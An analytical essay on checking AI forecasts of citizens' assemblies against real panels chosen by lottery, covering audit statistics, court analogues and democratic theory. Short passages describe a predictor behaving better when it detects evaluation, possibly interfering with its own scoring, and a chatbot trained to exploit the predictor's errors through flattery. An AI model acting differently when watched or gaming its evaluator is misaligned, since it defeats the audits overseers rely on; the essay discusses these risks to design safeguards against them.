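A model that remembers some poll results can score well even if it can't predict new ones. Suppose it recalls the results of eight polls out of ten and answers 50 percent on the other two. Its average penalty is 0.05, far better than the 0.20 for using the base rate in Dallas. On ten new polls, it would answer 50 percent each time, and its average penalty would be 0.25.

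Changing the names does not reliably fix this. Few countries have suspended two half-built reactors and asked 471 citizens what to do, so a model could recognise the case from the details the forecast requires. Even if the panel's report were missing from its training data, a model could infer the verdict from later events in that data, such as builders returning to the reactors.

Developers could first ask the model what each panel decided and discard the polls whose results it knows. This removes the most obvious cases, but a model that can't name the result may still have learned enough in training to favor the correct answer. Using only polls held after the model's training data ends is safer. Developers then have to block web searches, or make sure they return nothing published after the forecast date, because a single newspaper article can reveal the result.

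The other methods are also exposed to this problem, but less so. An analyst who already has a poll's result may choose the version of the regression that fits it. The training data for the chatbots in *DeliberationBench* may have included material about the four polls. Nobody asked the chatbots to reproduce the results, so this probably made little difference, but an experiment on future polls would rule out any effect.

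In a clean test, the developer records the forecast before the verdict exists. The model and the prompt stay fixed from then on, and someone outside the company holds a dated copy. The protocol has already set the wording and the counting rule. The developer lists in advance which polls will count, so that nobody can drop embarrassing results afterwards.

Every method should receive the same information. If the AI model is given the panel's first survey, the no-change forecast should start from that survey too. Otherwise the model may be more accurate only because it had better data. The comparison should also cover polls on several unrelated subjects, because the questions in a single poll are not independent tests.

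Organisers could provide a quicker but weaker test using results they have never published, such as an old poll's figures by age or region. A model that has memorised the overall result would have an advantage, so its forecasts should be compared with a baseline that predicts the overall result for every group.

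## Convening some of the bodies to test the predictor

A developer with a thousand value questions can't afford to convene a mini-public on each, but it can convene them on a randomly chosen few. Suppose each question is whether a mini-public would support one of a chatbot's current defaults, such as declining to give its own view on abortion. The predictor records the probability of a majority in favour and the expected percentage in favour for every question, and someone outside the company keeps a dated copy of these forecasts. A public lottery then picks 20 of the questions, and organisers convene a mini-public on each. These are the audit runs, and their verdicts can't be in the predictor's training data.

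The lottery has to come after the forecasts, because a developer that knew the 20 questions in advance could give the predictor extra computing time on them, and the scores would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the other 980. The developer also can't swap a drawn question for a cheaper or less embarrassing one, because the predictor may do worst on the questions that are awkward to put to the public.

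The examiner then compares the predictor's average Brier score with that of a no-change forecast and with the repeatability limit, which organisers can estimate by splitting some panels into twins. Suppose the no-change forecast scores 0.20, the predictor 0.12, and the limit is 0.07. The largest possible improvement on the no-change forecast is then 0.13, and the predictor achieved 0.08, or about 62 percent of it.

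The no-change forecast uses the panel's first survey, which exists only for the 20 questions that the lottery picked. For a fair comparison, the predictor should make a second sealed forecast on those questions after seeing the survey results. Its original forecast still shows how well it predicts without survey results, as it must for the other 980 questions.

### Where the idea comes from

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar arrangement for supervising autonomous systems in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a human judgment, it flips a coin that lands heads perhaps 0.001 percent of the time, and it asks the human only on heads. A million decisions would therefore lead to about ten consultations. Whether or not it asks, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say.

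The human can spend a long time on each consultation because consultations are rare and the system doesn't wait for the answer. Christiano points out that the "human" could be a group, or even a "democracy-in-the-loop". He also argues that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that the human would have made too. Audits can reveal only wrong predictions. If an assembly would endorse a harmful default, a predictor that correctly predicts the endorsement passes the audit.

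*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for work on the idea. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) applies it to online forums, where a trusted moderator would judge a few comments and a model would predict how the moderator would judge the rest.

*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) extended the approach to evaluations in general. In its example, forecasters predict the scores a respected reviewer would give to 100 research papers, and the reviewer then scores ten chosen at random. With so few to read, the reviewer could spend 40 hours on each paper instead of four. Leike's call to continually check simulated mini-publics against real people is the same idea, although he did not specify a random draw.

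### Federal courts that predict state courts

American federal courts have forecast another body's decisions for decades. When citizens of different states sue each other in federal court, the judge usually has to apply state law. If the state's highest court has never ruled on the issue, the judge predicts how it would rule. Lawyers call this an Erie guess, after *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, the 1938 Supreme Court decision that made federal courts follow state judges' rulings as well as state statutes. In most states, the federal court can also ask the state's highest court for the answer, which is called certifying the question.

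State courts later check some of these courts' predictions, but nobody picks which ones at random, so the predictions' accuracy is hard to measure. *An Erie Silence* (Shaull, 2019) examined 100 of these predictions, known as Erie guesses, from federal courts in the Eighth Circuit. The states' highest courts later agreed with 23, rejected 5 and never cited the other 72. The guesses were right in 82 percent of the cases where the state court responded, but if the state courts had ruled on the other 72, the overall figure could have been anywhere from 23 to 95 percent.

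*Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) examines a harder task, predicting that a state's highest court will depart from its own precedent. It collects 97 cases in which a federal court made such a prediction. State courts later confirmed 46 of the predictions and rejected 21, a success rate of 69 percent among the resolved cases. The other 30 remain unresolved, so the rate for all 97 could be anywhere from 47 to 78 percent.

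A forecaster who always expected the precedent to survive would have been right in only 21 of the 67 resolved cases. Clerkin collected only cases in which the judges predicted a change, so their advantage over that forecaster doesn't establish their skill. A fair comparison would also include the cases in which they expected the precedent to stand.

State courts also took about eight years on average to confirm or reject a prediction, and the law could change in the meantime. In 1973 a federal judge in Ohio predicted that the state would no longer let railways defeat certain claims over missing crossing signals by showing that the victim had also been careless. An appeals court disagreed. Ten years later, after a new statute, Ohio's highest court abandoned that defence for all negligence cases. Clerkin counts the prediction as confirmed, although the appeals court may well have been right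 about Ohio law in 1973. An audit run should therefore take place soon after the forecast, on the date the proxy question specifies.

State judges can also read the federal predictions before they rule. In 1992 Mississippi's highest court noted that a federal court had questioned one of its earlier decisions, and added, "We agree." All 23 agreements that Shaull found come from courts that cited the federal prediction, so some of the predictions may have helped bring about the rulings that confirmed them.

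Certification could be a better test, because the federal court gets an answer to the question it asked. But a court usually certifies a question instead of predicting the answer, which leaves no forecast to score. Judges also choose which questions to certify. Mondaq's *Certified Questions to State Supreme Courts Are Especially Rare* cites a Federal Judicial Center study in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court granted about 90 percent of motions to certify and the Third Circuit about half. Some courts in the Eighth Circuit consider how unsettled the law is and how often the issue is likely to recur, according to Shaull. The questions they certify are therefore probably harder and more important than the ones they answer themselves. Federal judges could get a usable estimate of their accuracy by writing down a prediction in every case and certifying some of the questions by lottery.

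The state court can also leave a question unanswered. Koehn Breland (2024) describes a dispute over Tennessee's cap on punitive damages in which the state supreme court did not settle the question a federal court had certified to it. In 2018 a federal appeals court predicted that the state court would find the cap unconstitutional. The state court has since indicated the opposite, and Tennessee courts were still applying the cap nearly five years after the prediction.

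A court's wrong prediction affects the people in the case. Costa, a federal appeals judge, wrote an opinion about a litigant who wanted to reopen a case because, years after it ended, the court's prediction of state law turned out to be wrong.

### How many audits, and at what price

If the predictor names the winning side in all 20 audit runs, its true error rate could still be almost 14 percent. A predictor that is wrong with probability e gets all 20 independent questions right with probability (1 − e)²⁰. For e = 0.139 this is 5 percent, so a predictor with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake more than 95 percent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 5 percent or more in the same way takes 59 audits without an error.

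At an assumed $300,000 each, which fits Leike's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars, the audits would cost:

| Audits, all correct | Highest plausible error rate (percent) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | $6 million |
| 29 | 10 | $8.7 million |
| 59 | 5 | $17.7 million |
| 299 | 1 | $89.7 million |

A single mistake raises the number needed for the 5 percent limit from 59 to 93, and a second raises it to 124.

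The examiner often can't expect a perfect record, because the bodies' decisions are themselves unpredictable. In the earlier example of a 500-person poll with true support of 54 percent, even a perfect predictor would name the winner only 93 percent of the time. It would call 20 such polls without a mistake 23 percent of the time. With the 100-person assembly in that example, the chance of 20 correct calls in a row would be about one in 500. It therefore makes sense to count errors on lopsided questions, where a good predictor should almost never be wrong. On close questions, the examiner should compare Brier scores with the repeatability limit.

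A deliberative poll can answer many questions in one weekend, which makes each answer much cheaper, but these are not independent tests. Let r be the correlation between the predictor's errors on two questions in the same poll. Then k questions in each of n polls are worth about

nk / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent questions. With 20 polls, ten questions each and r = 0.3, this is 200/3.7, or about 54. Two more polls would bring it to 59, for a total of $6.6 million instead of the $17.7 million that 59 separate mini-publics would cost.

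Adding questions to a poll soon helps very little. With r = 0.3, a poll is worth at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent questions. Ten questions are already worth 2.7, and 47 questions, as in the Dallas poll, would be worth 3.2. The 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues took from four polls would be worth at most 13. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, so the first few audits should also measure r. Organisers can probably lower it by covering several unrelated subjects in one weekend, but members would then have less time for each.

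The lottery has to fit this format, so the developer could sort its 1,000 questions into 100 sets of ten before making any forecasts, then draw 20 sets. Every question still has the same chance of an audit, and the organisers know that each set will fit into one poll.

Even 54 independent questions may not be enough to show that the predictor is better than a no-change forecast. Suppose its Brier penalty is 0.05 lower on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√54, or 0.027, so the advantage is slightly less than two standard errors. A developer with a modestly better predictor might spend $6 million and get an ambiguous result.

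Polls that others pay for can add to the evidence. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 since 1988, or about four a year. Sealing forecasts of these polls would cost almost nothing, but it would take about five years to cover 20 of them. Their sponsors also choose the topics, so good scores on tax reform and energy would not show how well the predictor does on chatbot defaults. These polls would be most useful for ruling out bad predictors before the developer pays for its own audits.

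### Correcting the average forecast

Twenty audits can do more than test the predictor, because the developer can also use them to correct its forecasts as a group. The method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few expensive measurements. To estimate an average, they take the mean of all the predictions and subtract the mean error on the cases they have measured:

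estimate = average forecast − average of (forecast − verdict) in the audits

Suppose the 1,000 forecasts average 62 percent support for the chatbot's defaults. In the 20 audits, support averages 4 points below the forecast, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The corrected estimate is 58 percent, with a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 53 to 63 percent.

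Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. *AutoEval Done Right* applies it to testing AI models, using a small set of human judgments to correct a much larger set made by AI.

The forecasts are useful if the predictor's errors vary less than the verdicts do. If support in the 20 audits varied from one default to another with a standard deviation of 18 points, the audits alone would estimate average support with a standard error of 4 points. Reducing that to 2.2 points without the forecasts would take about 65 audits, so the predictor saves the developer from convening 45 more mini-publics, which would cost $13.5 million at the assumed price. The saving holds even though the forecasts were 4 points too high, because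 the developer can use the audits to measure that bias and subtract it.

If the forecasts are poor, subtracting their errors can make the estimate worse than the audits alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version with a weight, λ, that prevents this:

estimate = λ × average forecast + average of (verdict − λ × forecast) in the audits

Suppose the forecasts for the 20 audited questions averaged 60 percent and the verdicts averaged 56. With λ = 1 the estimate is 58, as before, and with λ = 0.5 it is 57. With λ = 0 the forecasts have no effect, and the estimate is the audits' average, 56. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a suitable λ its variance is no greater than that of the audits alone.

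Both versions assume that the developer did not train the predictor on the audit results. If the developer retrains the predictor on the 20 verdicts, it will probably fit those questions unusually well and the correction will be too small, so the developer will need new audits. If each audit is a ten-question poll, the developer should calculate the standard error from the differences between the 20 poll averages, not between the 200 questions.

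The predictor's errors account for only part of the 10-point spread. In the earlier example, the selection of members and their discussions alone gave a 100-person assembly's result a standard error of 6.5 points. If the audits used such assemblies, the predictor's own errors would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, since 6.5² + 7.6² is roughly 10².

The correction applies only to the average. If the predictor expected 52 percent of members to support a default, subtracting 4 points gives 48 percent, just short of a majority. Because individual errors vary by 10 points, a mini-public would still have about a 42 percent chance of supporting the default.

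Opposite errors can also partly cancel in the average. Suppose the predictor overestimates support by 12 points on questions about political content and underestimates it by 4 points on questions about medical advice, with equally many of each. The average forecast is then 4 points too high. Subtracting those 4 points from every forecast leaves the political forecasts 8 points too high and makes the medical ones 8 points too low instead of 4. The developer could correct each topic separately, but would need 20 audits per topic to estimate each correction as precisely.

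A corrected average is therefore useful for judging the defaults as a whole, for example to see whether average support has risen since the last revision. A developer who wants to know about a particular default should convene a mini-public on it.

### Questions that audits can't reach

A random draw will usually miss rare questions, however important they are. If ten of the 1,000 questions are high-stakes, a draw of 20 misses all of them 82 percent of the time. The developer can audit all ten, at a cost of about $3 million, and draw the rest at random. To average over the whole list, the developer must then weight each audited question by one over its chance of selection, so that the high-stakes ones don't count too heavily. This only works for high-stakes questions that somebody has already listed, so it doesn't help with one that first comes up during an emergency and needs an answer within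 the hour.

Some bodies can never meet, such as 500 randomly chosen citizens briefed on a security flaw that has to stay secret, or an assembly that studies one question for ten years. Christiano considered asking a predictor what someone would say after training they never received. He thought a sufficiently capable predictor might be able to answer, but assumed for his proposal that people would have to set up the real consultation to get good predictions. If a predictor does well on weekend polls, that is some reason to trust its forecast of a month-long assembly, but much less reason to trust its forecast of a ten-year one.

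Organisers can't test a forecast about a future public until that public exists. They can seal a forecast of what Americans will decide in 2035 and convene a panel that year, but a developer who needs the answer now has to act without that check. Yearly audits would at least show how quickly verdicts change, and whether forecasts made three years ahead are less accurate than those made three months ahead.

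A predictor might also do better when it expects a check. Bengio and colleagues note that language models can increasingly tell when someone is evaluating them. The main defence is to choose the questions to check by lottery. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes Christiano's argument that if a system can't foresee the draw, there can't be any noticeable difference between the questions people will check and the ones they won't. A system that does well on the checked questions should then do equally well on the others.

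This argument covers only questions that could have come up in the lottery. A predictor could detect that no panel will be convened on a question, for example because it concerns the public of 2060 or needs an answer in five minutes, and answer it differently. Good behaviour on auditable questions is therefore weaker evidence about these. The argument also concerns average performance. If the predictor gave a badly misleading answer to one of the 1,000 questions, the lottery would pick that question only 2 percent of the time. Even then, the examiner would see only one wrong forecast, which could easily be an honest mistake.

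### Forecasts that influence the members

Suppose 51 percent of an assembly would support a proposal if its members saw no forecast, and publishing a forecast moves support 3 points toward the predicted outcome. If the predictor forecasts a pass, support rises to 54 percent and the proposal passes. If it forecasts a defeat, support falls to 48 percent and the proposal fails. Either forecast comes true, so the audit can't show which one matches what the members would have decided on their own.

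Sealing the forecast until after the vote keeps it from influencing the verdict on the audited questions. Organisers and members can see the question, but nobody who can influence the verdict should see the answer. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor allow for the effect of its own answer, but that doesn't settle which answer to give here, because either one would be accurate once published.

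Everyone's forecasts have to be sealed. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if several groups run predictors and each hides only its own answers, the predictors can still influence the outcomes through one another. If three AI companies publish forecasts for an assembly that only a fourth company is auditing, sealing the fourth company's forecast does little to keep forecasts from influencing the assembly. The companies could agree to use the same lottery and keep secret all their forecasts for the questions it draws.

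Dai at first thought that hiding the answer during training would make self-confirming predictions impossible, but later reported a change of mind. Alex Turner, another researcher, had objected that the scoring happens on a physical machine in the same world as the predictor, so the predictor might find a way to interfere with the scoring. This concern applies to much more capable or badly secured systems. It would be hard to influence an assembly with a paper forecast locked in a notary's safe.

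The developer will eventually want to publish or act on some of the other 980 forecasts. To allow for this, it can make the proxy question conditional: "If no forecast of this verdict reaches the members before they vote, will a majority support the default?" If a newspaper prints the forecast before the vote, the examiner discards that audit, whatever the result. For questions without an audit, the forecast describes how members would vote if they hadn't seen one, so publishing it later doesn't make it wrong.

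This condition doesn't protect the wider public. If newspapers keep reporting that citizens "would approve" of a company's defaults, people may come to accept them, and next year's panels will come from the same public. The audits would then find more support for the defaults, and the forecasts would be accurate. To detect this, organisers could show past forecasts to a random half of an ordinary survey sample and compare the two halves' opinions.

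Suppose the developer chooses its next predictor by testing five in audits with published forecasts and keeping the one with the best score. A predictor whose confident answers sway members will tend to win, even if nobody intended this. Bengio and colleagues use the term consequence-invariance for the rule that training must ignore the effects of the predictor's answers, and this rule also excludes this kind of selection. Sealed audits fit the aim of the rule, because a forecast that nobody reads can't improve its own score by swaying members. The developer can later add the verdicts to the training data as ordinary records of what the assemblies decided.

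### Members who ask a chatbot

A sealed forecast can still reach the members indirectly, because many of them will ask a chatbot about the issue. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people's ratings differed after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot by an average of 0.94 points out of 10, up or down, on American policy and 1.30 points on AI policy. Some of this change occurs because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, but many participants also said the conversation had changed their views.

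If the chatbot and the predictor come from the same company, they may be biased in the same direction. The chatbot would then move members towards the view the predictor forecasts, and the predictor would score well partly because the company's own chatbot swayed them. Using a rival's chatbot may not help much, since all six models in the experiment moved opinion in similar ways.

An assembly that lasts five weekends can't keep its members away from chatbots, so organisers could treat the chatbot as part of the briefing. They would name one assistant in the protocol, fix its version and instructions, and have the advisory group check its answers for balance. To measure its effect, organisers could give the assistant to a random half of the small groups and ask the others to avoid chatbots until the final survey. If the two halves reach different verdicts, the developer learns that its forecast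 depends on which assistant people use.

### Training a chatbot to please the predictor

Training a chatbot on the predictor's feedback is cheap and fast, but it steers the chatbot towards the predictor's mistakes. The chatbot drafts several answers to a sensitive question, the predictor estimates how many members of a mini-public would approve of each, and training rewards the chatbot for the answers with the highest estimates.

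For example, suppose the chatbot writes 100 answers that would each get 55 percent approval, and the predictor's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of its 100 estimates will be around 80 percent. The developer chooses that answer and believes that four in five citizens would approve of it, but it is no better than the others. With ten candidates instead of 100, the highest estimate would be around 70 percent.

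The predictor in this example has no bias and would pass an audit on questions drawn before the selection. Real candidates would differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest estimate would usually bring some true improvement along with the exaggeration. Training probably makes the exaggeration worse than a single choice does, because the chatbot can learn what the predictor overrates. For instance, if the predictor overrates answers that mention "both sides", the chatbot will learn to mention both sides even where one is plainly wrong.

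Prediction-powered inference can't fix this with the original audits. The 4-point correction came from a random sample of the original questions and answers, and the trained chatbot's answers are no longer like that sample. The lottery has to draw from the answers the chatbot gives after training, so the developer needs a new round of audits whenever it trains the chatbot further.

Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent the problem either. It is meant to stop the predictor from developing goals of its own, but Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees still allow people to build the predictor into a system that pursues goals. Even a predictor without goals of its own makes mistakes, and a chatbot trained against it can exploit them.

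Hewitt and colleagues advise against training on their comparison with deliberative polls. A chatbot could move people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll through flattery, for example, rather than argument. A developer who wants to train on forecasts anyway can limit the damage by choosing among ten answers instead of a hundred, and by keeping a second, separately built predictor out of the training. If the first predictor's estimates keep rising while the second's stay level, the chatbot has probably started to exploit the first one's errors, and the developer should stop training and convene some real panels.

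## Deciding what a forecast verdict may be used for

A predictor that has done well in its audits might give an 80 percent chance that an American citizens' assembly would want chatbots to decline to give opinions on abortion. A company that changes its chatbot because of this forecast assumes that an assembly's verdict would be a good reason to make the change, and that an accurate forecast is as good a reason as the verdict itself. People can accept one assumption and reject the other. Someone may accept that the forecast is accurate but distrust assemblies. Others may admire assemblies but think a forecast can't replace actually holding one.

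### Why a real verdict might count

Fishkin argues that a good random sample has roughly the same opinions as the public before deliberating, so its opinions afterwards are evidence of what the public would think with the same information and time to talk. In a 2011 Japanese poll he cites, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 percent once participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. A government that wants to follow public opinion has to choose between those two numbers. Fishkin compares them to a jury's votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote.

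The argument fails if the sample doesn't resemble the public. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, doubt that assemblies are representative enough, because assemblies are small, recruit from imperfect population lists, and include only a minority of the people invited. A deliberative poll of 500 people reduces the first problem but not the other two.

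Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues instead that diverse groups reason well. According to Lazar and Manuali's summary of her view in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), democratic discussion pools knowledge scattered among many people and lets people with different kinds of knowledge correct one another. For example, a nurse and a landlord will probably notice different faults in the same proposal.

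An older mathematical result, the Condorcet jury theorem, shows that adding people can also improve a verdict by itself. If 101 people each have a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two options, and they judge independently, the majority picks it about 84 percent of the time. But if each person has a 45 percent chance, the majority picks it only 16 percent of the time, and with 501 people it almost never does. Adding people therefore improves the verdict only on questions that individuals tend to get right. Assembly members also influence one another, which breaks the assumption of independence.

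### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that mini-publics are well informed but opposes letting them decide for everyone else. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017), she argues that good deliberation and resemblance to the public are harder to combine than supporters hope. Organisers who care most about the quality of deliberation have no reason to insist on a cross-section of citizens, and might do better with experts or by adding some foreigners. Deliberation also makes members less representative, because they go home with opinions that the public doesn't share.

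Lafont also considers someone who wasn't in the assembly. If the members all hear the same evidence and vote 60 to 40, an outsider who learns only the result can't tell which side she would have joined. Lafont calls accepting the verdict anyway "blind deference", which *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines as deferring to someone without any reason to expect their decision to match the one you would have made with the relevant information. The outsider could study the assembly's arguments, but then she is trusting her own judgment and no longer needs the vote.

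Fishkin replies that the deference isn't blind when a poll shows why people changed their minds, as the Japanese one did. Ideally, he would hold a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state pays everyone to deliberate in their own community. Until then, he sees mini-publics as second best. Lafont answers that asking most citizens to follow a few takes a society further from self-government, so it can't be a second-best way to reach it.

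A better reply is that if a large, representative sample splits 60 to 40, about 60 percent of the public would have joined the majority. An outsider who knows nothing relevant about herself therefore has about a 60 percent chance of being one of them. Lafont's claim that citizens have no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority is wrong for this outsider. She concedes something close to this in her answer to the political theorist Robert Goodin, where she agrees that a person who follows majority rule because it will get her her way most often is not deferring blindly.

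Most people know something about themselves that bears on whether they would agree with an assembly. A devout Catholic who hears that 60 percent of an assembly supported assisted dying has little reason to think she would have done so too. A predictor could help her by forecasting how people with her convictions would vote after deliberating. Those forecasts would need separate audits.

Even an accurate forecast of a person's own vote would leave out the reasons for it. Lafont gives the example of a majority that favours editing the genes of human embryos. Someone who simply adopts this view can't tell whether editing is acceptable because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh serious risks, and the two reasons have different implications for the next question.

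Few people have time to study the reasons for every decision. A round-up of replies to Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* describes Mark Warren's suggestion that people follow the work of mini-publics on issues they care about and trust mini-publics on the rest. Lafont objects that this could distort a referendum. If people with no view of their own vote as the mini-public recommends, support for a policy might rise from 65 to 80 percent, making its opponents seem far more isolated than they are.

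### Groups that stay together

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object to treating democracy as calm discussion among randomly chosen individuals. In their view, people form political opinions as members of groups such as churches, parties and movements, and democracy lasts because groups that lose one contest expect to bargain again. An assembly dissolves after its final vote, so it can't keep a bargain or build loyalty.

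One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but then had to include patients and donors' families, who had other ideas of what was fair. It took a decade to reach a rule that most of those involved could accept, though not everyone was happy with it.

An assembly might have written a similar rule in a few weekends, but it would not have created a community of people who understood the rule, had fought over it and would notice if it stopped working. However, kidney patients share an obvious interest and meet through their hospitals. People are unlikely to spend ten years organising over a question such as whether a chatbot should volunteer its opinion of a user's novel.

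Organised groups also tend to miss people who lack time, money or confidence, whom a lottery can reach. Farrell and Han acknowledge that such groups can do harm, citing the civic associations that helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany, and they accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role. Their criticism therefore counts most where an organised public already exists. For example, a company deciding how its chatbot should talk to deaf users should consult deaf people's organisations before it turns to a forecast about the general population.

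### Minorities, outsiders and errors that everyone shares

A well-informed majority can still treat a minority badly, as the Sofia poll on Roma neighbourhoods suggests. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries that "democratic" AI could impose one set of values on everyone. He points out that the Christian majority in the United States cannot make other people go to church. Lafont likewise holds that majorities, even after deliberation, may not settle questions of fundamental rights.

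Supporters of mini-publics can accept this and keep questions about rights off the ballot. The assembly could decide how a chatbot discusses religion by default, but not whether it may refuse to serve Muslims. Supporters can also add a ballot option that lets each user choose, which many assembly members would probably prefer to a single rule. Neither remedy is complete, because someone has to decide which questions involve rights, and people disagree about that too.

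People outside the country have a different complaint. A company may forecast what Americans would decide and then apply the result in Kenya. Separate forecasts for each country would help, provided the company convenes some Kenyan assemblies to check the Kenyan forecasts.

Moral errors that nearly everyone makes are harder to guard against. In *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before*, Talbott mentions several rights that are now settled, including women's right to vote and freedom from slavery. An assembly drawn from the voters of 1800 would probably have rejected some of these rights, and a good predictor would have forecast the rejection. When independent voters are each more likely to be wrong than right, the Condorcet theorem implies that their majority is even more likely to be wrong.

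The best reply is that the alternatives share the problem, since the company's staff, the legislature and the moral philosophers of 1800 grew up in the same society. Deliberation at least exposes members to arguments they wouldn't otherwise hear, and Talbott himself has argued that legislation by deliberative poll could be a better form of government. This supports preferring an assembly to other fallible bodies, but it doesn't show that the assembly's verdict is correct. A company can reasonably treat the verdict as a strong consideration that it needs a good argument to override.

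### What is lost when nobody meets

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) notes that a deliberative poll already shows a hypothetical will, meaning what the public would want if it deliberated. Forecasting the verdict adds a second hypothesis, about what the sample would say. The paper recalls Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a supercomputer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. A forecast of a verdict can be made without asking even one person.

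Lazar and Manuali assessed several projects that use language models in collective decisions, including the models that Gudiño and Jarrett trained to stand in for individuals. They used six democratic values as their standard. They hold that equality, authorisation and participation matter in themselves, and that the other three matter for their results. Applied to forecasts of an assembly, their list looks like this:

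| Value | What an assembly offers | What an accurate forecast offers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone on the list has a chance of a seat | Nobody has a seat |
| Authorisation | Citizens take part in a decision made in their name | Nothing, unless someone with authority adopts the forecast |
| Participation | Members practise being citizens | Nothing |
| Conciliation | The losing side can see how it lost | A probability and a record of past scores |
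| Transformation | Members change their minds by meeting opponents | A prediction that they would |
| Collective intelligence | Members pool what they know | Possibly the same conclusion |

The losses are smaller for outsiders than for members. A poll of 500 gives each American adult about one chance in half a million of taking part, so the average person loses almost nothing if it is cancelled. But if the country held 20 such polls a year, roughly one adult in 500 would take part over fifty years, and many more would know someone who had. Leike counts the loss of this chance to take part among the drawbacks of simulated mini-publics, since part of a real one's appeal is that anyone could be chosen.

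The loss of conciliation is harder to make up for. Lazar and Manuali argue that people accept defeat more readily when the procedure is simple enough to check, as a majority vote is. A language model's output is opaque and open to manipulation, so the losing side has an easy excuse to reject it. Sealed forecasts and public audits partly address this, because anyone can check how often the predictor has been right. But someone who loses under a particular forecast wants to know whether that forecast is right, and they can't learn this from the predictor's average score.

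A forecast also comes without reasons that the woman could challenge, though she can still argue that an assembly would have decided differently. An assembly publishes its reasons, and if the facts behind them turn out to be false, she can ask for the question to be reopened. Lafont likewise values courts because they give the losing party a reasoned judgment that it can use in its next challenge.

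Simulated debates may not fill this gap, although anyone can read them and Leike suggests that users could write in their own background and watch themselves being represented. The simulations of the Shin-Kori panel produced thoughtful transcripts but the wrong verdict, so a transcript may have little to do with what would move real people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* concludes that its results are evidence against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

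Leike also concedes that nobody is to blame when a simulated verdict goes wrong. Engineers can correct the training data, but no person made the decision. A company could avoid this by requiring a named employee to adopt each forecast and publish an explanation. Without such a rule, it can use "the public would have wanted this" as an excuse. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using such tools to justify outcomes after the fact, and a company with a thousand forecasts will find some that support what it already planned to do.

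Lazar and Manuali's objection that stand-ins treat people's preferences as fixed applies less well here, because a good predictor forecasts how opinions would change. But the forecast doesn't produce that change. Several hundred people left a real weekend of deliberation in Dallas with a better opinion of their opponents, and forecasting the result would not have made them less hostile.

### The argument from scale

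Most of these losses assume that the forecast replaces a meeting, but no meeting would be held on the great majority of an AI system's value questions. At $300,000 each, assemblies on a million questions would cost $300 billion. Leike estimated in 2023 that one dollar of computing could simulate a deliberation lasting tens of hours. Without a forecast, the company would realistically decide by itself, with no participation by outsiders and often no reasons given to them.

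Critics of forecasting accept part of this. Lafont concedes that citizens may not need an opinion on low-stakes technical questions. Lazar and Manuali write that equality and authorisation matter much more for the state's coercive power than for how chatbots converse, and see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots.

But small decisions can add up. Whether a chatbot mentions adoption by default when someone discusses an unwanted pregnancy matters to one person in each conversation, but over tens of millions of conversations it may affect how a whole country thinks about the subject. A question therefore counts as small only if its total effect across all users is small.

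Leike's example suggests when to hold deliberative polls and when to forecast them. He says a democratic process could write a constitution for an AI system, but could not judge every piece of data used to train the system on that constitution. A few hundred general rules would fit into a few dozen deliberative polls with ten questions each, which a large AI company can easily afford. Forecasts become necessary when someone has to apply the rules to millions of cases, especially where two rules conflict. The number of cases therefore doesn't justify a company's never consulting anyone about the rules.

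Cheap forecasts could also reduce the number of real assemblies, because a finance director may object to paying $300,000 for an answer that a forecast can give for a dollar. A company could commit in advance to a minimum number of real assemblies that rises with the number of forecasts it uses. The audits would count towards the minimum, so the money would pay for both evidence and participation.

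### A correct forecast of a bad verdict

In an invented case, a company asks in 2027 whether chatbots in care homes may pretend to be a resident's dead spouse if this calms the resident. The predictor gives an 80 percent chance that an assembly would allow it. The company convenes an assembly to audit the forecast, and 64 percent of the members vote in favour. By 2040 nobody has learned anything new about the effects on residents, but almost everyone sees the practice as a degrading deception.

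The predictor's penalty is 0.04, and nothing that happened by 2040 changes it. The company would have made the same mistake using only the forecast, and might well have made it without any forecast. The case therefore doesn't count against the predictor as a predictor.

Fishkin could say that the assembly correctly reported what the public of 2027 would have thought, and that a new assembly should now report what the public thinks. Landemore claims that diverse groups reason well, not that they are infallible, so she could ask who was missing from the assembly. People in the early stages of dementia might have raised the objection that everyone else took thirteen years to see. If many such cases were found even in diverse assemblies, that would be evidence against her view.

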